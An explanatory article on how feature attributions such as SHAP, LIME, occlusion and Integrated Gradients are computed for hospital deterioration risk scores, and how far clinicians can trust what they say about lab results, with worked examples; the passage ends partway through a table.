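# Feature attributions for clinical risk predictions: how far clinicians can trust what they say about lab results

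## Risk scores in hospitals and the explanations shown with them

A feature attribution is a number showing how much one input, such as a lab result, raised or lowered a statistical model's prediction for one patient. Hospitals run such models on electronic records to estimate which patients will soon deteriorate, die or develop sepsis (a reaction to infection that damages the organs). Some display the main contributing inputs next to the score. This raises the questions of whether the display describes the model correctly and whether it helps clinicians tell right predictions from wrong ones.

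In an invented example, a 71-year-old woman is on a surgical ward two days after a bowel operation. At four in the morning, a nurse records a respiratory rate of 26 breaths a minute. The patient's latest blood results include a lactate of 3.4 mmol/L, which is high and can mean her tissues are short of oxygen, and a creatinine of 1.9 mg/dL, up from 1.0 at admission, which suggests her kidneys are working less well. Software recalculates her risk, the result crosses the hospital's threshold, and an alert appears on the nurse's screen with a bar chart beside it. The longest bar is for lactate, followed by creatinine and then respiratory rate. The doctor on call has a few minutes to decide what to do.

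### What a risk model computes

A risk model uses a patient's recorded data to estimate the probability of a future event. Each input is called a feature. One example is eCART, an early warning score from the company AgileMD. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) describes 97 features: age and body mass index, vital signs, lab values, the time of day, entries by nurses and respiratory therapists (such as the percentage of oxygen a patient is breathing), and trends. Other models also use diagnoses and medical history.

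The training data came from 901,491 admissions to seven hospitals in Illinois. The team divided each stay into eight-hour blocks and paired the record at the start of each block with the outcome during it, which was death on the ward, transfer to intensive care, or neither. Most blocks had no event, so the team removed uneventful ones until events made up half of the data. An algorithm then searched for the combinations of features that best separated blocks with an event from those without. This search can select any feature associated with deterioration, whether or not it is a cause, so a long bar for creatinine does not prove that the kidneys are causing the patient's decline.

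The model produces a score from 0 to 100, which AgileMD scales by specificity, the share of uneventful observations that fall below a given cut-off. A score of 93 is therefore higher than about 93% of the observations that no event followed. It does not mean a 93% chance of deterioration. By default, moderate risk starts at 93 and high risk at 97. When Churpek and colleagues tested the model on past admissions to 21 other hospitals, death or transfer to intensive care followed within 24 hours for 9.0% of the scores at or above 93, and for 14.2% of those at or above 97. Across all scores the figure was 1.3%, according to the summary that AgileMD filed with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which Innolitics reproduces. A patient who triggers an alert is thus at roughly seven times the usual risk, but will probably have neither event in the next day.

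Many risk models add up their inputs on a scale other than probability, the log-odds. For a probability p the conversion, there and back, is:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

Suppose the chart for the surgical patient uses this scale and compares her with a patient whose risk is 1.3%, or log-odds of −4.33. That comparison patient is the chart's reference, or baseline. Lactate adds 0.9, creatinine 0.6, respiratory rate 0.4 and everything else together 0.1. Adding these to the baseline gives −2.33, or a risk of about 9%. The change in percentage points that a bar represents depends on the starting risk. Lactate's 0.9 multiplies the odds by about 2.5, which raises a risk of 1.3% to 3.1%, but a risk of 30% to 51%.

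Logistic regression, the older method behind many medical scores, computes the log-odds as a weighted sum of the inputs, so anyone who has the weights can multiply the lactate by its weight to get its contribution. The second version of eCART worked this way, but the fifth uses gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions (is the respiratory rate above 22? if so, is the systolic pressure below 100?) that ends in a number, and boosting adds up many such trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier ones left. Lactate can appear in dozens of places, under different conditions each time, so it has no single weight. The same lactate may add a great deal to the score for a patient with low blood pressure and almost nothing for another patient. Neural networks are no easier to interpret, because they pass the inputs through successive layers of weighted sums and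 non-linear functions, and their individual weights have no clinical meaning.

Developers accept this for the sake of accuracy. Given one random observation that was followed by deterioration and one that was not, eCARTv5 scores the first higher 83% of the time, compared with 78% for the logistic version. Churpek and colleagues acknowledge that newer data and the added trends may account for some of the gain. They also rank the features for the model as a whole, with the highest respiratory rate of the past 24 hours at the top, but the ranking is the same for every patient, so the doctor can't use it to learn why the alert fired for this woman. The first limitation they list is that models of this kind are difficult to interpret, and they call for methods that would show clinicians which variables drive an individual patient's risk.

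Such a method has to work on the finished model from outside, and the explanation it produces is called post-hoc. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) reviews 31 studies in which clinicians and other users evaluated explanations. Over 80% of the studies used post-hoc methods that work with any model or with images. The best known for tabular records is SHAP, which computes or approximates Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution to the prediction over all orders in which the features can be revealed to the model.

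### What appears on the screen

Epic Systems, whose record software held 42% of the American acute-care market in 2024 according to TechTarget, supplies its own risk score, the Deterioration Index. According to the hospital group Asante, the score uses 17 inputs, including vital signs, lab values, age, supplemental oxygen and heart rhythm. At Houston Methodist, a hospital system in Texas, the software updates the colour-coded score every 15 minutes and shows it on the nurses' summary report and on display boards. Staff can also add it as a column to their patient list. Physicians can see the score with its contributing factors by opening the overview report in the patient's chart, according to Houston Methodist's *Epic Deterioration Index Module (EDI) for Providers* (2021).

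UNC Health's *Deterioration Index Score Champion Dr. Nick Piazza* (2022) describes how one physician uses the index. A column in his patient list shows the coloured score, how it has changed, and the time since someone last reviewed it. He has gone to the bedside several times because the score jumped, and he treats such a jump much as he would a change in vital signs.

When *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events* compared the Epic index with other scores in 2021, Epic had not published the index's structure, parameters or training. Outsiders cannot check the listed factors against the calculation without those details. Listing factors also does not make a score accurate. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 comparison over 362,926 patient encounters, ranked eCART first and found that NEWS, a point score that a nurse can add up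 by hand, outperformed the Epic index.

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which researchers at Johns Hopkins developed for sepsis, shows its reasons more prominently. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) describes a page that lists the values the model used and puts a star beside the most influential ones, with no numerical ranking. The software replaces a value with the population mean, recalculates the risk, and stars the value if the risk changes substantially. In the hospital studied, TREWS also held back its alerts until the record contained a sign of organ dysfunction, so that the clinician had something to verify.

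eCART's display, as the FDA summary describes it, consists of the 0-to-100 score, the odds of deterioration in the next 24 hours, and a yellow or red risk category. The registry entry for AgileMD's *eCARTv5 Clinical Deterioration Suite* adds that clinicians review the trend and "contextual information" as well. The bar chart in the opening example, with a number on each feature, is closer to what researchers put in front of clinicians in studies.

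All three systems are in use. AgileMD lists eCART as in production for hospitals with Epic or Oracle records, and *Comparison of Deep Learning Approaches Using Chest Radiographs for Predicting Clinical Deterioration* (2025) reports that UW Health in Wisconsin uses the threshold of 93. *The Potential of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Prognosis of Sepsis* (2025) reports that TREWS runs widely across the Johns Hopkins network. The Epic index was among the widely used tools in a review of 22 validation studies that TechTarget covered in 2026. More than half of American hospitals use Epic's separate sepsis model, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

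### What clinicians want an explanation for

*The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, 2026) reports interviews with seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units. Twelve of the fourteen said that an explanation should prompt someone to review the patient in light of everything else known about them. Seven valued explanations as a safety check and as relief when there is too much information to sort through. Ten wanted explanations to point to something they could act on, such as a trend in blood pressure. A senior nurse said that a patient's length of stay adds little as a reason, since everyone knows that long stays bring complications.

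The doctor on call could use the chart to check the score. If it attributes the alert to a respiratory rate of 62, and the nurse meant to type 26, she can discount the alert. The chart could also help her find the problem, because a rising lactate together with a rising creatinine points towards poor circulation, and after this operation perhaps towards a leak from the bowel. She could then decide what to do, such as repeat the lactate or call the surgeon. She also has to justify her decision. A patient on her way to intensive care will ask why, and a named lab result is a better answer than a red number. The chart could help her justify the decision to colleagues too, though that is not always a good thing. A junior doctor in Rahman's study expected such tools to become "bargaining chips" between clinical teams, because people trust data in black and white over someone's intuition.

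Surveys find that clinicians strongly want explanations. Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, showed 39 nurses and physicians five synthetic cases that a neural network had placed at high risk. Each case came with three kinds of explanation: a feature attribution, the changes in values that would make the alert disappear, and a rule of the form "if these conditions hold, then high risk". Participants rated explanations as important even before they worked through the cases, when they had seen only one example of each kind. They liked attributions best, and 30 of the 39 wanted only the top few features. Physicians valued explanations more after working through the cases, but nurses did not. Brown and colleagues suspect that this is because nurses follow set protocols, which an explanation seldom changes.

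Clinicians who work with a deployed system seem less interested in explanations. Henry and colleagues interviewed 20 physicians and nurses at a community hospital where TREWS had been running for at least six months. None fully understood the model, and some wrongly believed that it checked values against fixed limits, as the old alert had done. They did not think that knowing its logic in an individual case would change their decisions, and they had little time to look at the feature importances. Their trust came from watching the system over many patients, from colleagues who endorsed it, and from studies of its accuracy. Twenty interviews at one hospital with a well-liked system are limited evidence, but these clinicians were describing their daily work, whereas Brown's participants were answering a survey, on which they spent an average of 48 minutes. Rahman's interviews may reconcile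 the two findings. Her participants expected explanations to matter most while a tool is new or the user is junior, and less once the tool has a record. Six of them put accurate predictions ahead of accurate explanations.

### Faithfulness, plausibility, persuasiveness and reliance

Half of Rahman's participants also preferred explanations that matched their own way of thinking. One doctor, comparing explanations from two methods for the same correct prediction, favoured the one that "fits with my ground truth". He was judging plausibility, or how well an explanation agrees with what clinicians already believe. For example, a deterioration alert that lists lactate as the top factor is plausible to clinicians who have seen high lactate in patients with shock.

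Faithfulness is how well an explanation describes what the model computes. A rough test is to rerun the model for the surgical patient with a normal lactate. If her score drops sharply, the long bar for lactate has some basis in the model, but if it hardly changes, the bar is suspect even if it looks sensible.

Persuasiveness is how far an explanation moves a clinician towards the model's output, whether that output is right or wrong. For example, a doctor who had put a patient's risk at 3% might raise her estimate to 8% after seeing a chart explaining the model's output. Reliance is acting on the output, rather than saying that one trusts it. The doctor would be relying on the output if she arranged a transfer to intensive care because of it.

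Any of these can occur without the others. The time of day is among eCART's inputs, so a correct chart could include a bar for four in the morning. The doctor would find that odd and ignore it, so the chart would only be faithful. Software that uses a crude approximation may attribute to lactate an effect that the model took from the patient's oxygen setting. If the doctor finds this reasonable but keeps the estimate she already had, the chart is only plausible. A chart might also show two obscure blood indices that the model barely used and about which she has no opinion, and still raise her estimate from 3% to 8% because she takes the exact-looking bars as a sign of careful work. Reliance doesn't require a chart. If the ward's protocol requires a call to intensive care whenever the score turns red, she calls whether or not she believes the score.

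Over-reliance means following the model when it is wrong. For example, a clinician might move a stable patient to intensive care because the laboratory mixed up two blood samples and someone else's lactate raised the score. (A 9% forecast can be correct even if nothing happens to the patient, since events should follow about nine in a hundred such forecasts.) Several of the clinicians Henry and colleagues interviewed feared over-reliance in others, and one had seen people stop assessing patients once a tool gave them instructions. The physicians said that they themselves followed their own judgement whenever they disagreed with the system.

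Such statements are evidence about trust, but clinicians' actual reliance on a model can differ from what they say. Brown and colleagues warn that self-reports do not always agree with objective measures. Participants in their survey reported that attributions raised their trust in the model's predictions, with an average agreement of 0.54 on a scale from −2 to +2. But the researchers had designed all five cases to be high-risk, and an expert clinician had confirmed that they looked high-risk, so the ratings don't show whether the same attributions would have raised trust in a false alarm just as much.

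## How an attribution to a lab result is calculated

An attribution method compares the model's output for a patient with its output for a reference, then divides the difference among the features. For example, an invented model with two inputs, lactate and creatinine, has an output of −3.0 in log-odds for a reference patient with normal results. A high lactate alone raises the output to −1.8, and a high creatinine alone raises it to −2.4. Both together raise it to −0.6, so the difference to be divided between them is 2.4.

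### Averaging over the orders

Each lab's effect depends on the other, so there is no obvious way to divide the 2.4 between them. High lactate adds 1.2 if the creatinine is normal and 1.8 if it is high. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing what a group earns together among its members. The members join one at a time, and each one's share is the average of what it adds on joining, taken over every possible order. With two labs, there are two orders to average over.

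| Order | Lactate adds | Creatinine adds |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate first | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Creatinine first | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Average | 1.5 | 0.9 |

The averages are the Shapley values, and they add up to 2.4. For a model with d features, the value for feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of features that leaves out i, including the empty group, and |S| is the number of features in S. v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known, which in this example means using the patient's values for those features and the reference values for the rest. The right-hand bracket is the change in the output when feature i is added to S. The fraction is the probability that the features in S, and no others, come before i in a random order. With two labs, it is always 1/2. If the model also used respiratory rate, the weights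 for lactate would be 1/3 for the empty group, 1/6 for creatinine alone, 1/6 for respiratory rate alone and 1/3 for both together.

High lactate and high creatinine together add 0.6 more than the sum of their separate effects. The Shapley rule gives half of that to each lab, so the two averages don't show how much comes from the interaction. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) proposes interaction values that keep the parts separate. Here they would be 1.2 for lactate, 0.6 for creatinine and 0.6 for the combination. A chart with one bar per lab cannot show the combination's value separately.

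### Log-odds or percentage points

The same calculation gives different proportions when the outputs are probabilities instead of log-odds. The four outputs become 4.7% for the reference patient, 14.2% with high lactate, 8.3% with high creatinine and 35.4% with both. Lactate adds 9.4 percentage points if it comes first and 27.1 if it comes second, an average of 18.3. Creatinine adds 3.6 or 21.2, an average of 12.4. Each lab adds more when it comes second because the risk is already higher. Lactate's bar is 1.47 times as long as creatinine's on the probability scale, compared with 1.67 times on the log-odds scale.

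With two labs, switching from log-odds to probabilities cannot change which has the larger Shapley value, but with three features it can. Suppose the model's output in log-odds is −3.0 with lactate alone and −4.0 with creatinine alone. Adding a high respiratory rate raises the first to −0.25 and the second to +0.25. Lactate's Shapley value is then 0.25 larger than creatinine's in log-odds, but 4.7 percentage points smaller in probabilities. Two hospitals could therefore run the same model on the same patient and list different labs first if one uses log-odds and the other uses probabilities.

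A reader also cannot convert a finished bar between log-odds and probability. Adding lactate's 1.5 to the reference output gives log-odds of −1.5, or a risk of 18.2%. This is 13.5 percentage points above the reference risk, but the calculation in probabilities assigns lactate 18.3 points.

### Removing one lab at a time

A quicker method, occlusion, replaces one value in the patient's record with a reference value and measures how far the output falls. Replacing the high lactate lowers the output from −0.6 to −2.4, so lactate gets 1.8. Replacing the high creatinine instead lowers it to −1.8, so creatinine gets 1.2. These add up to 3.0, although the patient's output is only 2.4 above the reference output, because each replacement also removes the interaction between the two values, which is therefore counted twice. The stars on the TREWS page come from a calculation of this kind, but they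 are shown without numbers, so readers are unlikely to add them up.

Occlusion can also miss a lab's effect entirely. If either high result alone raised the output to −0.6, and both together raised it no further, removing one would change nothing. Both labs would get an attribution of zero, even though the patient's output is 2.4 above the reference. The Shapley rule would give each lab 1.2.

A doctor who suspects that the laboratory mixed up the lactate sample needs the occlusion figure. Subtracting it from the patient's output gives −2.4, the score the model would produce with a normal lactate and everything else unchanged. Subtracting the Shapley value instead gives −2.1, which the model does not produce for any of the four combinations.

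### The properties behind Shapley values

The argument for the Shapley rule is that no other rule has a certain set of properties, or axioms. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, set out four:

- **Efficiency:** the attributions add up to the difference between the patient's output and the reference output. The bars for lactate, creatinine and everything else account for the whole rise in the score.
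- **Symmetry:** two labs that add the same amount to every group get the same attribution, whatever their names or their position in the record.
- **Dummy:** a lab that never changes the output gets zero. If the model ignores potassium, potassium has no bar.
- **Additivity:** if a score is the sum of two models, a lab's attribution for the score is the sum of its attributions for the two models.

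Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They derive the same Shapley values from a different list of properties. The main property they add is consistency, which means that if a model changes so that a lab result adds at least as much to every group of other inputs as before, its attribution must not fall.

Older methods can break this rule, as Lundberg, Erion and Lee show with a small decision tree that uses fever and cough. The tree assigns a risk of 80 to a person with both symptoms and 0 to everyone else, for an average of 20. An earlier method follows the person with both symptoms down the tree and credits each symptom with the change in the average risk at its split. Fever comes first and gets 20, and cough gets the remaining 40. A second tree adds 10 points for anyone with a cough, so cough matters more and moves to the first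 split. The earlier method then lowers cough's credit from 40 to 25, even though its Shapley value rises from 30 to 35.

The same authors asked 34 people recruited online to divide the 60-point rise in the first tree. The most common answer was an equal split, which matches the Shapley values. This is evidence that Shapley values seem plausible to people not selected for expertise in machine learning, when the tree has only two questions.

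The axioms don't define what it means for a lab result to be unknown. The software can insert a reference value for creatinine or estimate it from the patient's other results, and the two choices give different Shapley values when labs are correlated. Sarpong and Commey consider this choice of v(S) often the most consequential one in the calculation. The axioms therefore determine a single way to divide the output only after someone has chosen v(S).

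### Avoiding the sum over all groups

The 97 features of a model such as eCARTv5 can form 2⁹⁷ groups, or about 1.6 × 10²⁹. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for the exact formula at about 20 features.

KernelSHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's paper, replaces the sum with a regression. The software builds artificial patients by giving some features the real patient's values and the others reference values. It runs the model on each of them and fits a linear formula that predicts the output from which features have the patient's values. A mixture in which k of the d features have the patient's values gets this weight:

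(d − 1) / [ C(d, k) × k × (d − k) ]

C(d, k) is the number of groups of size k. The weight is infinite when k is 0 or d, which forces the formula to match the model's output exactly for the reference and the real patient. In the two-lab example, the formula must start at −3.0 and the two contributions must add up to 2.4. The two remaining mixtures give 1.2 for lactate and 0.6 for creatinine, a sum that is 0.6 too small. Least squares splits this shortfall equally, giving 1.5 for lactate and 0.9 for creatinine.

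If the software ran every mixture, the regression would return the exact Shapley values. With 97 features it can run only a sample, so the result is an estimate that can vary between runs. The software uses the weights to choose which mixtures to run. A mixture with one of the 97 features from the patient has 95 times the weight of a mixture with two.

TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees instead of sampling. Suppose one tree adds 1.0 to the score if lactate and creatinine are both high, 0.2 if only lactate is high, and nothing otherwise. If a patient's lactate is known to be high and creatinine is treated as unknown, TreeSHAP follows the high branch at the lactate split and both branches at the creatinine split, weighting those two by the share of training patients who followed each. If a quarter of them had high creatinine, the output is 0.25 × 1.0 + 0.75 × 0.2, or 0.4.

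Repeating this for every group would still take far too long, so the algorithm sends all the groups down the tree together. At each branch it records what proportion of the groups of each size arrives there, because the Shapley weights depend on group size. The work for each leaf then grows with the square of the tree's depth instead of doubling with every added feature. Additivity lets the software add up the results from all the trees. Lundberg, Erion and Lee report 0.08 seconds to explain one prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10 with 100 features. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) describes a faster method, in which the work grows only in proportion to depth.

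*Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) describes two ways for the software to handle unknown features. By default, it uses the branch shares from training, as described above. It can also treat the features as independent of one another. Readers cannot tell which method was used from a chart labelled only "SHAP".

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, estimated that explaining 137,778 mortality predictions from neural networks would take 300 hours with KernelSHAP and 64 with LIME, a method described below. They advise against both for such models. Their totals come to about eight seconds and two seconds per prediction, which is fast enough for a doctor opening one chart but too slow for a hospital that recalculates every explanation each time the scores update.

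### LIME: a straight line fitted near the patient

LIME stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, and it also fits a linear formula to artificial patients. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, start from the idea that a complicated model may be close to a straight line in the neighbourhood of one case. The software creates variants of the patient, runs the model on each, and chooses the simple formula g that minimises:

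Σ π(z) × [ f(z) − g(z) ]² + Ω(g)

Here f(z) is the model's output for variant z, and π(z) is a weight that shrinks as the variant becomes less like the patient. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, which in practice limits the explanation to a few features. The original method explains the probability, but the two-lab example uses log-odds to make the comparison with Shapley values easier.

Suppose the weight halves for every lab that the software resets to its reference value. The best-fitting line then gives lactate 1.6 and creatinine 1.0, which add up to 2.6, slightly more than the actual difference of 2.4. If all four combinations count equally, the line gives 1.5 and 0.9, the same as the Shapley rule. If nearly all the weight is on variants close to the patient, the figures approach 1.8 and 1.2, the values from occlusion. Somebody has to choose how quickly the weight falls, and the patient's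 record doesn't determine that choice. Lundberg and Lee object that LIME's usual settings are rules of thumb that can violate efficiency, consistency or both.

LIME's attributions also depend on which variants the software happens to draw, a source of uncertainty that *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the patient, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest measuring how well the linear explanation fits the model and showing the result to the user. Reporting a poor fit beside a bar chart would be a useful warning.

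### Integrated Gradients: moving from the reference to the patient

Another approach works for neural networks, because software can calculate their gradient, which is how fast the output changes when an input changes slightly. The gradient alone can be misleading. If the risk a model predicts rises with lactate up to 4 mmol/L and then levels off, the gradient at 8 mmol/L is zero, even though the lactate has raised the predicted risk a great deal.

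Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solve this by adding up gradients along a straight line from a baseline to the patient:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

In this formula, x is the patient's record, x′ is the baseline and F is the model. As α goes from 0 to 1, the model's input moves from the baseline to the patient's record, with all the labs changing together. The integral is the average gradient for lab i along this path. The attribution is that average multiplied by the difference between the patient's value for lab i and the baseline value.

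For the two-lab model, let l and c run from 0 at the reference values to 1 at the patient's values, and let the output be −3.0 + 1.2l + 0.6c + 0.6lc, which reproduces the four outputs above. Along the line, the gradient for lactate rises steadily from 1.2 to 1.8 and averages 1.5, while the gradient for creatinine rises from 0.6 to 1.2 and averages 0.9. As with Shapley values, the attributions always add up to the difference from the baseline. The software approximates them using a finite number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to come within 5%, and they advise developers to check that the attributions add up to approximately the right total.

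Whether Integrated Gradients matches the Shapley values depends on the shape of this model. For a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with baselines of 0 and values of 1 and 3, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the input with the value 1, while the Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective". They had also argued that Integrated Gradients was the only method of its kind with certain properties. Others found counterexamples to these uniqueness claims, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) offers four replacements for them. Integrated Gradients works poorly for decision trees because their output changes in jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

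### A score for each lab at each time

Many neural networks for hospital records treat each measurement in a series as a separate input, so Integrated Gradients gives the lactate from ten in the evening and the lactate from four in the morning their own scores. Brown and colleagues showed nurses and physicians attributions of this kind for a model with 55 features at various times after admission. Their baseline was the median of 100 randomly chosen training records. Before displaying the scores, they rescaled them using each patient's own average and standard deviation. One patient's oxygen setting at 25.8 hours was then 4.5 standard deviations above the average for all of that patient's features and times. A clinician can use such scores to rank the inputs within one case, but they are no longer amounts of risk, and a 4.5 for another patient may represent a larger or smaller effect.

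Du, Adamek and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records*, turn the record into a sequence of codes. Each lab result becomes a code for the test plus one of ten bands, from the lowest tenth of results to the highest. They chose Integrated Gradients over SHAP because the number of steps it needs does not grow with the length of the record. The baseline it compares the record against is a row of zeros in the network's internal coding, which does not correspond to any patient. The test and its band share one score, so a reader cannot tell whether the prediction rose because of the result or because someone ordered the test.

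Long records also produce far more scores than anyone can read. In *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, Yadav and Subbian (2025) used intensive care data with 231 features every five minutes for a week, or 465,696 combinations of feature and time. Their model made a new prediction every five minutes, and most of the 14 methods they tried scored every combination for each prediction.

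In two patients already in circulatory failure, the maps from gradient, SHAP and occlusion methods changed markedly from one prediction to the next, five minutes later. The gradient and SHAP methods also put nearly all the weight on the latest measurements. Yadav and Subbian count both as failures, the first because a patient's condition seldom changes much in five minutes and the second because the maps no longer show the early signs. But a model that reacted mostly to the newest values would produce similar maps. The two cases therefore show that the explanations are hard to use, but not whether they misdescribe the model.

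Developers can shorten the display by combining scores. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) notes that gradient methods score every cell separately, while a version of SHAP for sequences groups time steps. Adding up a lab's scores over time preserves the total but can hide changes between measurements. If the evening lactate lowered the output by 0.4 and the morning lactate raised it by 1.1, a single bar of 0.7 does not show that the lactate changed overnight. For occlusion, the developer must choose how long a stretch to blank out at once, and Yadav and Subbian point out that nobody knows the right duration for circulatory failure.

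### The same creatinine against different references

Every method described so far needs a reference, and changing the reference changes the attribution. This is easiest to see in a model that is a weighted sum of its inputs. Lundberg and Lee show that if the inputs are independent, the Shapley value of a lab in such a model is its weight times the difference between the patient's value and the average. Suppose each extra 1 mg/dL of creatinine adds 0.8 to the log-odds, and a man with long-standing kidney disease has a creatinine of 1.9 mg/dL.

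| Reference | Reference creatinine (mg/dL) | Attribution to his 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy adult | 0.9 | +0.80 |
| Average inpatient | 1.3 | +0.48 |
| The same man last month | 2.1 | −0.16 |

All three attributions are correct. His creatinine raises the model's output relative to a healthy adult or a typical inpatient, and lowers it relative to his own values a month ago. A doctor deciding whom to see first might want the comparison with other inpatients. A doctor wondering what has changed would want the comparison with last month, in which the bar for age would be close to zero because he is only a month older. If the chart isn't labeled with its reference, she may read "+0.48" as a sign that his kidneys are getting worse.

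In a model with interactions, creatinine's attribution can change when only the reference lactate changes. Creatinine got 0.9 against the reference patient in the two-lab example. If the hospital instead compares the patient with someone who has the same high lactate but a normal creatinine, the reference output is −1.8. Lactate then gets zero because it is the same in both people, and creatinine gets 1.2. Sarpong and Commey make the same point with the product of two numbers, and they recommend that studies report the reference along with the attributions.

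The reference can also be a group of patients. The software can replace the unknown labs with values from each member of the group in turn and average the model's outputs, or it can average the group's values first and run the model once. In a non-linear model the two methods give different results, and the averaged values may be a combination that no patient has.

### What the number means

The attribution of 1.5 to lactate is the change in the model's output, in log-odds, when the patient's lactate replaces the reference value, averaged over the orders in which the two labs can enter. It does not mean that lowering the patient's lactate with treatment would lower their risk by that amount. Sarpong and Commey note that attributions describe causes only under assumptions about how the data arose, which studies rarely state and which hold even less often.

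The attribution also doesn't measure how likely the prediction is to be right. Every term in the Shapley formula is an output of the model, and the formula doesn't use what later happens to the patient. If the laboratory swapped two samples and the high lactate belongs to someone else, the chart will still show 1.5 and 0.9, and the bars will still add up to 2.4. The bars would also add up for a model trained on the wrong outcomes. The software that Lundberg and colleagues published in 2019 can divide a model's error among the features instead of its output, but this requires the patient's outcome, which the doctor doesn't yet know when reading the prediction.

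## Why correlated lab results make attributions ambiguous

Software that calculates Shapley values has to fill in values for the labs it treats as unknown, usually by one of two rules. The choice of rule matters only when labs are correlated, as they often are. Creatinine tends to rise with urea, another waste product that the kidneys clear from the blood. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, falls with haematocrit, the share of blood volume taken up by red cells.

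Under the interventional rule, the software draws the unknown values from the whole population, regardless of the patient's known results. Under the conditional rule, it draws them from patients who have the same known results. Suppose a patient's urea is very high and the software treats her creatinine as unknown. The interventional rule fills in creatinine values from patients in general, most of them normal. The conditional rule fills in values from patients with a very high urea, most of them raised. In the notation of the previous section:

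interventional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

conditional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S ]

Here x_S is the patient's values for the known labs, X_R is the values of the remaining labs, which vary across the population, and E is an average. The vertical bar restricts the average to patients with the same known values. Comparing a patient with a single reference patient, as in the two-lab example, applies the interventional rule with a population of one.

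Sarpong and Commey consider the interventional rule the natural choice for debugging because it measures how the output changes when someone overwrites an input. For predictive importance, they consider the conditional rule more natural, since it measures how much one more result shifts the expected output.

A method's name doesn't always show which rule it uses. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) compares what the common methods are meant to compute with what they do compute. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional rule, but their KernelSHAP draws values for the unknown features without regard to the known ones, which makes it interventional. TreeSHAP with its default branch shares approximates the conditional rule.

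### A model that ignores urea

Suppose a model's output equals the patient's creatinine, measured in standard deviations above the average, and urea has no effect on it. The two labs follow a bivariate normal distribution with a correlation of 0.8, so patients whose urea is u standard deviations above average have an average creatinine of 0.8u. For a patient with both labs at 2, the outputs are:

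| Known labs | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Creatinine | 2 | 2 |
| Urea | 0 | 1.6 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

The rules differ only when urea alone is known. Under the interventional rule, urea never changes the output, so creatinine gets 2 and urea gets 0. Under the conditional rule, urea adds 1.6 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, an average of 0.8. Creatinine adds 2 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, an average of 1.2.

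A second patient has an average creatinine and a urea of 2, which can happen with dehydration or bleeding into the gut. The model's output is 0, which is average, and the interventional rule gives both labs 0. The conditional rule gives urea +0.8 and creatinine −0.8. These numbers reflect how a person's expectation of the output would change as they learned the results. Someone who learned only the urea would expect 1.6, then return to 0 on learning the creatinine. The numbers are misleading as a description of the model, because a doctor would conclude that the raised urea had pushed the score up and the creatinine had pulled it down. If the urea were a typing error, correcting it would change the attributions while the score stayed the same.

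Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, produced the same effect with data from 25,535 participants in a US health survey. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. The interventional rule gave body mass index no credit. The conditional rule gave it some because it correlates with the features the model uses, which left less for those features. A conditional explanation therefore depends on which features the developer lists, including any the model never receives. TreeSHAP is an exception, as Kumar and colleagues note, because the trees hold no information about features they don't use. For a tree that splits only on creatinine, it would give urea zero.

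### Patients who cannot exist

The interventional rule has a different problem. Haematocrit in percent is usually about three times haemoglobin in g/dL, so a patient with a haemoglobin of 6 g/dL might have a haematocrit of 18%. To measure the effect of the haemoglobin alone, the software keeps the 6 and draws a haematocrit from the population, perhaps 42%. No real patient has that combination, so the training data contained no examples to determine what the model should output for it, but the output still enters the attribution.

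The following invented models show how much this can matter. Both lab results are expressed in standard deviations from the average and, to keep the arithmetic simple, are always equal. The patient's results are both −3.

| Model's formula | Output | Interventional: haemoglobin | Interventional: haematocrit | Conditional: each lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −haemoglobin | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| −haematocrit | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
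| −3 × haemoglobin + 2 × haematocrit | 3 | 9 | −6 | 1.5 |

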